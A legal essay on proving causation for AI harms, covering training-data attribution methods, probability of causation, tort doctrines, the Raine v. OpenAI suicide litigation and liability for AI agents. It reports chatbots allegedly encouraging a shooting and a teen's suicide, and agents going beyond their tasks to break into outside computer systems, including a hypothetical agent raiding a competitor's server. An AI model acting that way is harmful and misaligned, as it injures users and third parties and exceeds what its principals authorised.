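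But an average over several models may not settle the case either, because the patient's claim concerns the one model the hospital used. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) distinguishes how newly trained models would behave on average from how one specific model would have behaved if its data had been different. Lawyers in toxic substance cases draw a similar line between general causation (whether a chemical can cause a disease) and specific causation (whether it caused this person's disease). *MAGIC* isolates the effect of the data by keeping the starting numbers and the order of the examples fixed. A court could ask for the same experiment if the developer had recorded both.

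### Training-data attribution

Retraining a large model is expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to estimate the result without doing it. Training-data attribution gives each training example a score for its effect on a particular output. Many methods use influence functions, which come from statistics. The influence of a training example *z* on an output *q* is roughly

influence(*z*, *q*) = *g*(*q*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ *g*(*z*)

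Here *g* is a gradient, the direction to move the model's numbers to make an example or output more likely. *H* is a matrix, the Hessian, which describes how sharply the error across all the training data rises as those numbers move in each direction. If the score is high, training on *z* pushed the model towards *q*. For a language model *H* is too big to calculate with, so methods such as EK-FAC and TrackStar approximate it. The formula also assumes that training reached a true minimum of error, which neural networks seldom do, as *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) explains.

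The score estimates what would happen if the developer removed one example and retrained the model. It is in effect a but-for test for data, and it has the same limitation. In case 3, even a perfect estimate would not identify either builder as a cause.

To measure a method's accuracy, researchers usually train many models on random subsets of the data and correlate the outputs the method predicted with the real ones. A correlation of 1 means the method ranked the outcomes perfectly, and 0 means it ranked them no better than chance. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) used 400 retrained copies of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019.

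| Method | Correlation with real retraining | Access to the training run |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | 0.98 | The whole run |
| SOURCE | 0.39 | Several saved stages |
| EK-FAC | 0.26 | The final model only |
| TrackStar | 0.18 | The final model only |

Ilyas and Engstrom's MAGIC method works backwards through every step of training. In their own tests on the fine-tuning of Gemma-2B, a model with two billion parameters, it scored 0.97 for accuracy when a random 1% of the data was removed, while older methods did no better than chance. Its accuracy falls when more data is removed, which could matter if one builder supplied a fifth of the dataset.

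MAGIC takes about three to five times as much computation as the original training for each output it examines. That is impractical for monitoring a whole product but might be feasible in a lawsuit about a single dose. Access is a larger problem, because outsiders can get only the finished version of models such as Llama and Qwen, so they can use MAGIC only on fine-tuning they carried out themselves. A patient would need the developer's cooperation or a court order.

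Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran similar tests on larger models in *dattri-LLM*. They gave three models of up to seven billion parameters brief extra training, then repeated it with single passages removed. On GPT-2, the smallest of the three, the estimates from AdamW-influence, a method that also follows the course of training, had a correlation of 0.845 with the real effects, against 0.833 for MAGIC. Even the largest of the three is much smaller than the leading commercial models, and Vary and colleagues note that the cost of retraining limits this kind of test to small scales.

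A court might care more about whether the highest-scoring examples contain the error at all. Sindlinger and colleagues trained small models with and without the sentences that supported particular facts. For a fact such as Paris being the capital of France, at most 35% of the ten highest-scoring sentences mentioned both the city and the country, and many of the rest mentioned only one. They warn that relying on such scores could lead to "unwarranted blame". They also cite earlier work on models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, in which documents supporting a fact were among the 500 highest-scoring only 30–55% of the time.

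Tracing a model's output to its source is harder when many training documents contain the same information. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) taught a four-billion-parameter model invented facts, so they knew which documents taught each one. When one document taught each fact, a method called TRAK found the right document about 90% of the time. When 50 documents taught each fact, TRAK found fewer than 10% of them, and the success rate of another method, EK-FAC, fell from 70% to 45%. A wrong dose that appears throughout a dataset may therefore be harder to trace than one that appears once.

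Yu and colleagues found that the usual methods average over a whole document, although only a few words state the fact. Scoring only the most influential words and using a different measure of error raised success rates by 35 to 72 percentage points. They still advise caution in high-stakes uses, and an ordinary keyword search also performed well in their tests.

Attribution is more convincing when someone checks it by retraining. Quirke and colleagues used MAGIC to score the data for fine-tuning a seven-billion-parameter model on biosecurity material. Filtering out the top-scoring 10% of the text and retraining increased the model's error by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they filtered out a random 10%. In a lawsuit, the scores are therefore most useful as leads that an expert can use to choose which labels to correct, and retraining with those corrections can provide the proof. Scores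 also vary between training runs, so *f-INE* (2025) proposes a statistical test that accounts for this variation.

### From error rates to a probability of causation

Suppose the dosing system's output is partly random. It gives the wrong dose in 60 of 1,000 runs of the patient's case with the bad labels, and in 20 of 1,000 with correct labels. The patient knows only that the run at the hospital gave the wrong dose.

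The bad labels account for 40 of the 60 errors, so the probability that they caused this one is

(60 − 20) / 60 = 67%

This excess share is above 50%, so the patient has shown on the balance of probabilities that the bad labels were a cause. If correct labels had led to 35 errors, the share would have been (60 − 35) / 60, or 42%, and the claim against the dataset builder would fail. The share exceeds 50% only if the bad labels more than double the error rate, which here means that correct labels would have led to fewer than 30 errors. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (Ninth Circuit, 1995), an American court used the same arithmetic when it asked for evidence that a drug more than doubled the risk of birth defects.

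Oddly, the dataset builder is better protected when the model is less reliable. If the baseline is 35 errors per 1,000 runs, the bad labels add another 25, yet the builder would escape liability to every patient. The developer might still be liable, because if a test against the reference table would have exposed all the wrong doses before release, the developer's excess share is 100% whatever the baseline.

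The excess share can stand for the probability of causation only if the runs match the accident, with the same patient details, version and settings. An error rate averaged over all patients could be badly wrong for a newborn. The labels must also be the only difference between the two sets of runs. If each set comes from a single trained model, some of the gap may be due to random variation in training.

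There must also be enough runs. With 1,000 of each kind, the 95% confidence interval for the 67% figure is about 45% to 80%. With 10,000 of each and the same error rates, it narrows to between 61% and 72%. A civil court does not require 95% confidence, but a defendant would point out that the first interval includes values below 50%.

The calculation also assumes, less obviously, that bad labels never prevent an error. Some of the 20 errors with correct labels might occur in runs that would have been correct with the bad labels. In that case the bad labels caused more than 40 of the 60 errors. The excess share is therefore a minimum, so a patient who can show only 42% has not proved causation, but the builder has not disproved it. The share also measures only but-for causation. If the bad labels and some other fault were each enough to cause an error, the calculation counts that error as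 not caused by the labels.

Finally, the court has to hold the random part of the system fixed. Suppose each run depends on one random number between 0 and 1. The dose is wrong if the number is below 0.06 with the bad labels, or below 0.02 with correct ones. A patient whose number was 0.035 was injured because of the labels, while a patient whose number was 0.01 would have been injured anyway. If the court instead imagined a new random number, correct labels would probably have prevented the injury, with a 98% chance of the right dose. But rerunning the system with the bad labels would probably have prevented it too, with a 94% chance, so almost any breach would look like a cause.

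This is a good reason to log the random numbers. An expert could then replay the run with the correctly trained model rather than rely on a percentage. The replay would not be conclusive, because a real system uses many random numbers and two models may produce quite different text from the same numbers.

### Inferring negligence from a malfunction

When a claimant can't get this evidence, the common law allows several alternatives. In many American states, product liability law lets a jury infer that a product was defective if it plainly malfunctioned, even without hearing exactly what went wrong. The counterpart of this malfunction doctrine in negligence is *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), under which the accident itself can be evidence of carelessness.

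Ramakrishnan wants courts to create a malfunction doctrine for AI in negligence law. It would apply if a model did something that would be a crime or an intentional wrong if a person did it, or violated a clear expectation of safety. A tenfold dose would probably qualify. The claimant could then go to the jury without further evidence of breach. One reason for the doctrine is that injured people may struggle to find expert witnesses, because many specialists have worked for the large AI companies, own their shares or depend on them for access to models.

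But even a plain malfunction may be weak evidence that a particular party was careless. The system in our example gives some wrong doses even with correct labels, so a wrong dose does not show whether the fault lay with the labels, the testing or the hospital. One version of *res ipsa* requires the defendant to have had exclusive control, which hardly anyone in an AI supply chain has. Ramakrishnan prefers a version in which the test is whether such accidents ordinarily happen because a class of people was negligent, but courts don't yet have much experience of what ordinarily causes AI accidents.

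Under the doctrine, the patient would also still have to prove causation. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favours strict liability, argues that this will often defeat claims against developers, because nobody can show that more testing would have prevented the injury. Ramakrishnan replies that courts already relax rules that would shut out a whole category of deserving claimants. For example, when a manufacturer fails to warn users, some courts presume that the user would have heeded a warning. A defendant might rebut that presumption by showing that the user habitually dismisses alerts, as the doctor in case 2 does.

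*Zuchowicz v. United States* (Second Circuit, 1998) is closer to the dosing case. Doctors at a naval hospital prescribed a woman twice the maximum dose of a drug, and she developed a fatal lung disease. The court held that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and an accident of that kind happens, a jury may find that the negligence caused it. Under this rule, a jury could find that the hospital's disabled alert caused the overdose.

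The rule is hard to defend once better evidence exists. If experts have run both versions of the model and found an excess share of 42%, a jury has little reason to infer from the breach alone that it probably caused the harm. A presumption is more useful for getting defendants to produce such evidence, since they usually hold the logs and training records. In *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (California, 1970), a father and son drowned in a hotel pool with no lifeguard, and nobody saw how. The court made the hotel disprove causation, partly because a lifeguard would have been a witness. A developer that kept no logs has similarly deprived the patient of evidence. In 2022, the European Commission proposed a presumption of causation for some AI claims, but the draft directive never became law. *Can there be responsible AI without AI liability?* (Noto La Diega and Bezerra, 2024) examines the draft.

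### The *Fairchild* exception

English law has a more radical exception. According to Whittaker, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce regards it as one possible answer to causation problems with AI. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), several employers had each carelessly exposed the same workers to asbestos, and the workers developed mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs or abdomen. Scientists could not establish whose asbestos had caused the disease. The House of Lords held the employers liable because each had materially increased the risk.

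The increase can be small. In *Sienkiewicz v Greif* (2011), a factory had raised a worker's risk by 18% over the risk from asbestos in the general environment. The Supreme Court held the employer liable even though the excess share was only about 15%. On those numbers, a patient with an excess share of 42% should win easily.

The obstacle for the patient is *Wilsher v Essex Area Health Authority* (1988), in which a premature baby lost most of its sight. The hospital had given the baby too much oxygen, but several unrelated conditions could also have caused the blindness, and the House of Lords refused to assume that the oxygen was to blame. The judges in *Fairchild* did not overrule *Wilsher*, because every possible source of the workers' disease was asbestos. Wrong labels from two builders resemble asbestos from two employers, but a case in which the cause could be either wrong labels or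 an unrelated flaw in the model is closer to *Wilsher*. The baseline errors in our example could come from any number of flaws. A court may also be reluctant to make an exception for scientific ignorance if the parties could have found the answer by retraining the model.

The main objection to *Fairchild* is that it makes defendants pay for harm they probably did not cause. If 100 patients each had an excess share of 42%, the dataset builder would compensate all 100, though its labels caused the error in perhaps 42 of them. The House of Lords softened this in *Barker v Corus* (2006) by limiting each employer's liability to its share of the risk. Parliament reversed that decision within months, but only for mesothelioma, so if a court extended *Fairchild* to the dosing case, the builder would probably owe about $417,000 of the $1,000,000 loss.

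### Market-share liability

Sometimes a victim knows which product caused the harm but not who supplied it. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (California, 1980), a woman had developed tumours after her mother took DES, a drug for preventing miscarriage. About 200 companies had made DES from the same formula, and she could not identify the one that made her mother's pills. The court allowed her to sue manufacturers that together had a substantial share of the market. Each would pay in proportion to its share of sales unless it proved it could not have made the pills.

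An AI claim could fit this pattern if three vendors had sold the same faulty table of doses, with market shares of 50%, 30% and 20%, and the developer no longer knew which vendor's table it had bought. The vendors would pay $500,000, $300,000 and $200,000. The rule does not help in case 3, where the patient already knows that both builders' labels went into the model.

Most AI products are not interchangeable in the way DES pills were. Two open-weight models with equal downloads may differ greatly in how much they would help a cyberattacker, so market share would be a poor measure of the risk each created. Several American states, including Illinois and Missouri, rejected market-share liability even for DES. Market-share liability also leaves the patient to prove that the faulty table caused the overdose. With 35 baseline errors, the patient would lose against all three vendors.

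Much of the problem in the DES cases was that the daughters fell ill many years after their mothers took the pills. When a developer buys data, it can record the source at little cost. If it doesn't, a court might reasonably place the burden of the missing record on the developer before making vendors pay for a table they may never have sold to it.

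## Proximate cause and how far liability reaches along the chain

Factual causation alone leaves many people who might be liable. All four parties in case 1 of the dosing error are but-for causes of the overdose, but so are the firm that sold the developer its computers and the manager who hired the doctor. Most of these people did nothing careless, so a negligence claim against them would fail anyway. But a careless person can also be a but-for cause of harm unrelated to their carelessness.

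Suppose the doctor skips the dose check, leaves work five minutes early as a result, and hits a cyclist on the way home despite driving carefully. Checking the dose would have kept the doctor at the hospital, so the missing check is a but-for cause of the collision. Yet nobody thinks the doctor should pay the cyclist. In *Berry v. Sugar Notch* (Pennsylvania, 1899), a tram was speeding when the wind blew a tree onto it, and the driver sued the borough responsible for the tree. At a lawful speed, the tram would have been somewhere else when the tree fell. The court called the tram's being there at that moment a coincidence and let the driver recover, because speeding does not make trees more likely to fall on trams.

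The proximate cause requirement excludes such harms. According to Choi's *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (2024), an intervening event, an unexpected category of risk, or enough time or distance can cut the link between a breach and an injury. Some judges have admitted that the cut-off is partly a policy choice. Dissenting in *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (New York, 1928), Judge Andrews wrote that the law's refusal to trace events past a certain point "is not logic. It is practical politics." In that case, railway guards helping a passenger onto a train dislodged a package of fireworks. The explosion knocked over some scales, which injured a woman further down the platform, and she lost her suit against the railroad.

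### Foreseeable harm

The English rule that the kind of harm must be reasonably foreseeable comes from *The Wagon Mound* (1961), an Australian appeal to the Privy Council. A ship's crew carelessly spilled oil in Sydney harbour. Sparks from welding set it alight, and the fire damaged a wharf. On the evidence, nobody could reasonably have known that this oil would burn on water. The ship's operators were therefore not liable for the fire, although they could have foreseen that the oil would foul the wharf.

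A defendant can be liable even if the exact course of events was unforeseeable. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen left paraffin lamps beside an open manhole, and a boy knocked one in. The resulting explosion was unforeseeable, but the House of Lords held the workmen's employer liable because burns from a lamp were foreseeable. A year later, in *Doughty v Turner*, a cover slipped into a vat of very hot liquid, and a chemical reaction threw the liquid over a worker. The Court of Appeal held that a splash was foreseeable but an eruption was not, and the worker lost. If the court had described the accident simply as burns from hot liquid, he would probably have won. The outcome can therefore depend on how specifically a court describes the accident, which matters a great deal when an AI system does something new.

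The extent of the harm doesn't have to be foreseeable either. If the patient in case 1 had a weak heart that nobody knew about, and a healthier person would have recovered from the overdose in a day, the liable parties would still owe the full $1,000,000.

None of the four parties in case 1 has a good argument that the overdose was unforeseeable. Wrong doses in a dosing system's training data could obviously lead to wrong doses for patients. The dataset builder would have a better argument if it had sold general medical text without knowing how the buyer would use it. Component suppliers generally face this problem of not knowing how their products will be used.

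American courts may consider foreseeability when they decide whether the defendant owed a duty, whether it breached that duty, and whether the breach was a proximate cause of the harm. Where they consider it matters because a judge normally decides duty, while a jury usually decides the other two. The majority in *Palsgraf* treated the injured woman's claim as a question of duty. Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, considers duty the most urgent of the three to reform, since a developer can end the case there by persuading the judge that the harm was unforeseeable.

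### Harm within the risk

Section 29 of the American *Restatement (Third) of Torts* instead limits liability to harms that result from the risks that made the conduct careless. This test and the foreseeability test often give the same answer, but they differ when someone hands a child a loaded gun and the child drops it on a toe. Anyone can foresee that a child may drop something heavy, but handing over a loaded gun is careless because the child may shoot someone.

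To apply the Restatement test, a court can ask what harm the missing precaution was meant to prevent. A dose check protects patients from wrong doses and does not protect cyclists, so the cyclist's claim fails. The overdose in case 1 is the harm that all four precautions should have prevented.

| Party | Missing precaution | Purpose of the precaution | Later failures the party could blame |
|---|---|---|---|
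| Dataset builder | Correct labels | To train a model that recommends correct doses | Missing test, disabled alert, unchecked approval |
| Developer | Test against the reference table | To find wrong doses before release | Disabled alert, unchecked approval |
| Hospital | Alert for doses above the maximum | To make a doctor stop before approving an overdose | Unchecked approval |
| Doctor | Check of the dose | To keep a wrong dose from reaching the patient | None |

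### Carelessness further down the chain

The dataset builder has the most other parties to blame. It can argue that the developer, the hospital and the doctor each had a later chance to prevent the overdose, and that their failures broke the causal chain between the wrong labels and the injury. Lawyers call a later act that breaks the chain an intervening or superseding cause.

This argument usually fails when the later act is ordinary carelessness. Under section 449 of the Restatement (Second), a later act does not relieve a defendant of liability if the likelihood of that act is part of what made the defendant negligent. Hospitals have dose alerts because doctors sometimes approve wrong doses, so the hospital cannot escape liability by pointing out that this doctor did. The same reasoning applies to the developer, which should test its model partly because hospitals and doctors miss errors.

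English law is similar. In *Webb v Barclays Bank* (2001), an employee injured her knee at work and a doctor then negligently advised an amputation. The Court of Appeal held that the employer was still liable for a share of the loss of the leg, and that medical negligence would have to be much more serious to break the chain of causation. By that standard, approving a dose without checking it would probably not relieve the earlier parties of liability in case 1.

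The result could change if the developer had discovered the wrong labels and released the model anyway, because the builder could then argue that responsibility for preventing the harm had passed to the developer. According to Choi, a developer has a stronger argument that harm was unforeseeable if somebody else retrained the model and it then behaved very differently. Choi is less certain about a doctor who makes an honest mistake while relying on an AI diagnostic tool, so the outcome in case 1 is likely but not certain.

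### When a user misuses the system on purpose

Deliberate wrongdoing breaks the chain more easily than carelessness. Suppose the doctor in case 1 noticed the tenfold dose and approved it to kill the patient. Correct labels might have removed the opportunity, but people label data correctly to prevent mistakes, not deliberate killings. A court would probably hold the doctor liable and clear the builder, the developer and the hospital. Criminal law has its own, stricter rule about free and deliberate acts.

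The result is different if the missing precaution was meant to stop wrongdoers. In *Home Office v Dorset Yacht* (1970), officers supervising young offenders on an island went to bed, and seven of them took a yacht and damaged another. The House of Lords held that the Home Office could be liable, because damage of that kind was the obvious risk of leaving the offenders unsupervised. If a developer carelessly releases a model that can plan cyberattacks and has no safeguards against doing so, an attack by a user is likewise hardly an independent event. Choi notes that courts have sometimes found it foreseeable that hijackers would use a system for their own purposes.

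The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce starts from a presumption against holding AI developers liable for other people's misuse. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) explains that the Taskforce compares a developer with a knife manufacturer, which surely knows that some customers will stab people but is not generally liable when they do. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes the Taskforce's statement that a developer or deployer is unlikely to be liable for a bad actor's misuse "unless the AI in question was obviously dangerous", or unless the developer or deployer could and should have prevented the misuse. Liability requires more extreme circumstances when the system's purpose is more general.

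Under English law, a defendant can also be liable for creating a "source of danger" that a third party then used. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* reports that the Taskforce thinks it "not impossible" that a developer could be liable in this way for releasing a system without suitable safeguards, but expects such cases to be rare. The law firm doubts that the knife analogy is as strong as the Taskforce suggests, because misuse of an AI model could do far more widespread damage. It also cites *Begum v Maran* (2021), in which the Court of Appeal found it arguable that a shipbroker owed a duty to workers at a dangerous shipbreaking yard in Bangladesh, where the ship it had sold was likely to end up. However, English judges are reluctant to recognise a duty to an unlimited class of people, and a general-purpose model could harm almost anyone.

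A better reason to doubt the analogy is that a knife manufacturer loses control of its knives when it sells them, while a developer that runs its model on its own servers can still refuse a request, monitor an account or close it. The Taskforce's second exception covers this kind of control and may be the more important of the two. A developer that publishes its model's weights gives up the power to intervene, so it would be easier to sue over the decision to publish than over a failure to stop a particular user.

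The generality that the Taskforce points to makes any one misuse of a model harder to predict, because a general-purpose model has many legitimate uses. But the most capable models tend to be general-purpose, and capability is part of what makes misuse dangerous. If generality alone raised the threshold for liability, the developers whose models could do the most harm would get the most protection. A court could avoid this by considering how predictable the misuse of a particular capability was, such as writing attack software, instead of considering the model as a whole.

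Ramakrishnan analyses misuse mainly in terms of who benefits from a model. Much of the benefit goes to people who never pay the developer, and negligence takes account of this better than strict liability does. For example, a hypothetical model might be worth $100 million a year to the public, earn its developer $20 million and enable $30 million of damage through misuse. A developer that had to pay for all the damage would withdraw the model, leaving the public worse off. Under negligence, a court would ask whether the developer could reasonably have reduced the damage. The argument is weaker for a harm so large that no ordinary benefit could outweigh it, and it does not protect a developer that left out a cheap and effective safeguard.

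A federal court in Florida may soon consider some of these questions. A woman has sued OpenAI there, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, and OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the case. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company argues that it had no way of knowing about the planned attack and had no obligation to warn anyone. In the first argument, OpenAI describes the risk narrowly, as one person's plan. The claimant will want to describe it more broadly, as violence by users whom a chatbot has encouraged.

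### *Raine v. OpenAI* and self-harm

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August. According to their *First Amended Complaint*, he began using ChatGPT in September 2024 for help with schoolwork. The defendants it names are several OpenAI companies, their chief executive Sam Altman, and unidentified employees and investors. In the original complaint, the parents called the death the predictable result of deliberate design choices, which is in effect an argument about proximate cause.

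Courts have traditionally treated suicide as an independent act that breaks the chain of causation. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a California appeals court applied this rule to negligence cases if the person understood the act and could have controlled the impulse. The court was more willing to allow claims against defendants who had intentionally inflicted mental distress, which gives claimants a reason to allege that a company acted deliberately.

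English courts have moved further from the traditional rule. In *Reeves v Commissioner of Police* (1999), the police knew that a prisoner was a suicide risk and failed to take proper precautions. The House of Lords held that his suicide did not break the chain, since the police had a duty to guard against it, though it halved the damages. By the same scope-of-risk reasoning, if a chatbot provider has a duty to protect users who disclose suicidal thoughts, it can't escape liability because a user died by suicide. It is difficult to say whether a provider has such a duty, because it does not have custody of its users as the police did.

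Two California cases suggest how a court might reason about words that influence someone's actions. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a radio station offered a prize to the first listener to find a travelling disc jockey, and two teenagers racing to win it forced another car off the road, killing the driver. The California Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the station. In *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), parents who blamed an Ozzy Osbourne recording for their son's suicide lost their suit, partly because the constitution protects speech and partly because the death was not foreseeable. A chatbot resembles the radio station more than the record, because it replies in real time to what one person has just written. However, neither case involved anything like months of private conversation.

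In its answer, filed in November 2025, OpenAI said that a full reading of the chat history showed that ChatGPT did not cause the death, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports. OpenAI cited Raine's own statements to ChatGPT that he had had suicidal thoughts for several years before using it, and said that the chatbot had directed him more than 100 times to seek help. The company also pleaded misuse, arguing that his unauthorised or unforeseeable use of ChatGPT had caused or contributed to any harm.

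These are separate defences, and some of the evidence could help either side. The earlier suicidal thoughts support an argument against factual causation, that he might have died without ChatGPT. But if he described them to the chatbot, they also made the danger easier to foresee. The referrals suggest that OpenAI took some care, but they may also show that the system repeatedly registered signs of risk while the conversations went on. The misuse defence will be hard to separate from foreseeability, because a company can expect some teenagers to break its terms of use.

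As in the dosing case, rerunning the model cannot show how a person would have reacted, so a jury would have to rely on the chat history and witnesses. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) predicts that the negligence and wrongful-death claims in *Raine* and similar suits will be decided on causation and depend heavily on their facts. The Raine family also claims that ChatGPT is a defective product, although courts have typically treated software as a service.

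*Raine* is now one of 12 cases in the ChatGPT Product Liability Cases, which the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) coordinated on 3 February 2026. The judge recommended San Francisco for further proceedings and stayed the cases until a trial judge was assigned, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). The claimants' motion, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), discusses eight of the suits, five of which are wrongful-death claims concerning people aged 16 to 48. No causation ruling or trial date has been reported in *Raine*.

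### Can the AI system itself break the chain?

In the examples so far, a person came between the developer's conduct and the injury. An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with little supervision, can take a harmful step that no person chose. Abungu imagines a hospital's scheduling agent that wrongly lowers the priority of a heart patient, who then dies. The developer might argue that the agent's decision, like a human scheduler's, was an independent act.

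Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer, Jake Moffatt, wrong information about a discount for bereaved travellers. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay $812.02.

Choi considers this a much weaker defence than blaming a malicious user. Even if nobody could have predicted the specific harm, the developer is likely to be responsible for releasing a volatile system without proper controls. If an AI system's act broke the causal chain, the victim might also have nobody left to sue, whereas a victim can still sue a criminal whose act breaks it.

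The Taskforce recognised that an AI system's autonomous acts are more like human decisions than an ordinary tool's behaviour is, and that human decisions sometimes break the chain of causation. But, as Freshfields reports, it was concerned that there might be no one else to hold responsible. It concluded that a developer or deployer is "highly likely" to be liable for harm from an AI system acting autonomously, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". The outcome would depend on the system's capabilities and limitations, how autonomous it was, and how closely someone supervised it or should have.

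Pinsent Masons takes this to mean that greater autonomy makes the developer's liability more likely. A&O Shearman points to another part of the statement, which accepts that at higher levels of autonomy courts may struggle to impose liability on AI providers without developing the existing law. Both readings are reasonable, because greater autonomy makes it easier to argue that somebody should have limited or supervised an agent, but harder to foresee what the agent will do.

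California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026 as *Civil Code section 1714.46*, bars defendants that "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the claimant from asserting as a defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". They may still raise any other affirmative defence, including evidence about causation or foreseeability, and present evidence about the comparative fault of "any other person or entity".

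In case 1, the developer could not defend itself in California by saying that the dosing system chose the wrong dose on its own. It could still argue that a test would not have revealed the error, that the harm was unforeseeable, or that the hospital and the doctor were more at fault. The wording clearly covers the developer, the hospital and the doctor, but it covers the dataset builder only if supplying data counts as developing the AI.

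The preserved defences address an objection from business. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025) records that the trade group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce feared the bill might exclude all evidence about an AI system, even evidence relevant to causation or another party's fault. Amendments in September 2025 clarified that defendants could still use such evidence. The analysis also found no example of a defendant successfully blaming an AI system's autonomy, which is the defence the statute bars.

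AB 316 may therefore have little practical effect. A developer can't avoid liability by arguing that the model did it, but it can still argue that no reasonable developer could have foreseen the model's behaviour, and the two arguments rest on nearly the same facts. Under both AB 316 and the Taskforce's statement, liability depends heavily on how a court decides whether an AI system's behaviour was foreseeable.

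### Foreseeable in kind or in detail

In 2026, AI agents broke into outside computer systems. A court could describe such an incident as an agent causing harm, entering another organisation's system without permission, or exploiting one specific flaw to get one file. Everything an agent might do is foreseeable under the first description, but almost nothing is under the third. Abungu expects claimants to describe the risk in general terms and defendants to emphasise the particular chain of events.

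Most of the scholars whom Abungu discusses favour describing the harm in general terms. Gabriel Weil would hold developers liable if they could reasonably have anticipated the general risk, even if not the specific harm. Maarten Herbosch thinks it is enough that the category of harm was foreseeable to a reasonable developer or user. But Matthew van der Merwe and colleagues note that it is unclear how courts will decide which injuries are unforeseeable. This uncertainty predates AI, as *Hughes* and *Doughty* show.

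The scope-of-risk rule helps a court choose a description. If a careful developer would have restricted the agent's network access because agents sometimes go beyond their tasks, a break-in is within the risk, however unusual the route. If the developer was careless only in failing to check the agent's arithmetic, a break-in is probably outside it. The description follows from the precaution the claimant says was missing, so neither side can choose whatever level of detail it likes.

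Courts judge foreseeability by what a reasonable person would have known when the defendant acted. Developers and deployers that release agents after well-publicised break-ins by other agents will find it hard to argue that this kind of harm was unforeseeable. The companies involved in the first incidents have a better argument, unless their own tests or earlier research had shown similar behaviour.

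Abungu also argues that it would be unfair to let developers escape liability because of unpredictability that they engineered. On this view, opacity and unpredictability result from "abstraction choices", in which developers favour accuracy and efficiency over interpretability and predictability. The argument probably overstates how much choice developers have, since nobody yet knows how to build an equally capable model that is easy to interpret. But they do choose whether to release a model that is hard to interpret and how much freedom to give it, and that may be enough to support the conclusion.

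Abungu's proposal is also narrower than the argument behind it. In states where foreseeability is part of the duty question, judges would accept generally that autonomous agents may injure people through misalignment (pursuing goals their developers did not intend), malfunction or misuse. Courts would still examine the facts closely when deciding breach and proximate cause, to keep liability from extending too far. A developer that lost on foreseeability at the duty stage could therefore argue it again to the jury. The proposal covers only personal injury, whereas victims of break-ins mostly lose data and money.

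American courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial losses, although Choi notes that data-breach cases have been an exception. Ramakrishnan would extend the developer's duty of care to economic and emotional injury when a model's behaviour closely resembles serious human wrongdoing. Many of the break-ins would qualify, because breaking into a computer system is a crime when a person does it. A court would compare only the behaviour, so it would not need to decide whether the agent intended anything.

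An agent's user may be a defendant too. *Acting with AI* (2026) proposes that courts consider five factors familiar from tort law: control, authorisation, reliance, foreseeability and how far the agent deviated from its assigned task. Suppose an employee asks an agent to compile a list of prices, and the agent breaks into a competitor's server to get them. The employee authorised the list but not the break-in. The developer controlled the agent's training, and the employer, as deployer, controlled what the agent could connect to. The employee therefore has the best defence of the three, but it would be much weaker if the agent had announced its plan and the employee had let it continue.

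Even if the victims of a break-in show that it was foreseeable, they still have to prove a breach of duty. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk that agents will harm third parties. Earlier break-ins may make this problem worse for some victims. Each one makes the next more foreseeable, but a developer that responds with every reasonable precaution has not been negligent, and a company whose files an agent copies anyway would have to bear its own loss.

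## Suppliers of data, base models and other components

American product liability law has a special rule for companies that make only part of a product. Courts developed it in disputes over engines, seats and chemicals, whose makers often had little say in what another company built from them. Dataset builders are in a similar position, as are developers of base models, the general models that other companies adapt.

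### Defective parts and substantial participation

The rule appears in section 5 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, a separate volume from the one on negligence. It covers anyone "engaged in the business" of selling or distributing components. The supplier is liable if the component itself was defective and the defect caused the harm. The supplier is also liable if it substantially participated in integrating the component into the product's design, the integration made the product defective, and that defect caused the harm.

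A supplier that sells a non-defective part and takes no part in designing the finished product is therefore not liable, even if that product is dangerous. The Tennessee Supreme Court adopted section 5 as an accurate statement of Tennessee law in *Davis v. Komatsu America Industries Corporation* (2001). The Texas Supreme Court applied the same rule in *Bostrom Seating v. Crane Carrier* (2004), after a garbage truck rolled over and injured its driver. Crane, which had designed the truck and chosen the seat, wanted the seat's manufacturer to cover its liability. Crane lost because nobody had shown that the seat was defective.

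According to *The Buck Stops Here*, an article in the Florida Bar Journal, a supplier usually participates substantially if it designs the component for a particular use in the finished product, helps the manufacturer alter the product to fit the component, or chooses which component would suit the product best. Following a customer's specifications is not enough. In *Zaza v. Marquess & Nell* (New Jersey, 1996), a sheet-metal company built a tank with holes for safety devices that nobody installed, and the court did not hold the company responsible.

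The main argument for the rule is that without it, suppliers would have to hire experts to examine systems they had no part in developing, as a federal appeals court reasoned in *Crossfield v. Quality Control Equipment* (1993). The main argument against it is that a victim may get nothing if the manufacturer is bankrupt. The Florida Bar Journal article replies that suppliers should not have to pay just because they have money. That is fair to suppliers, but victims could often go uncompensated in AI, where a small start-up may build its only product on a model from a much richer company.

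### Raw materials and sophisticated purchasers

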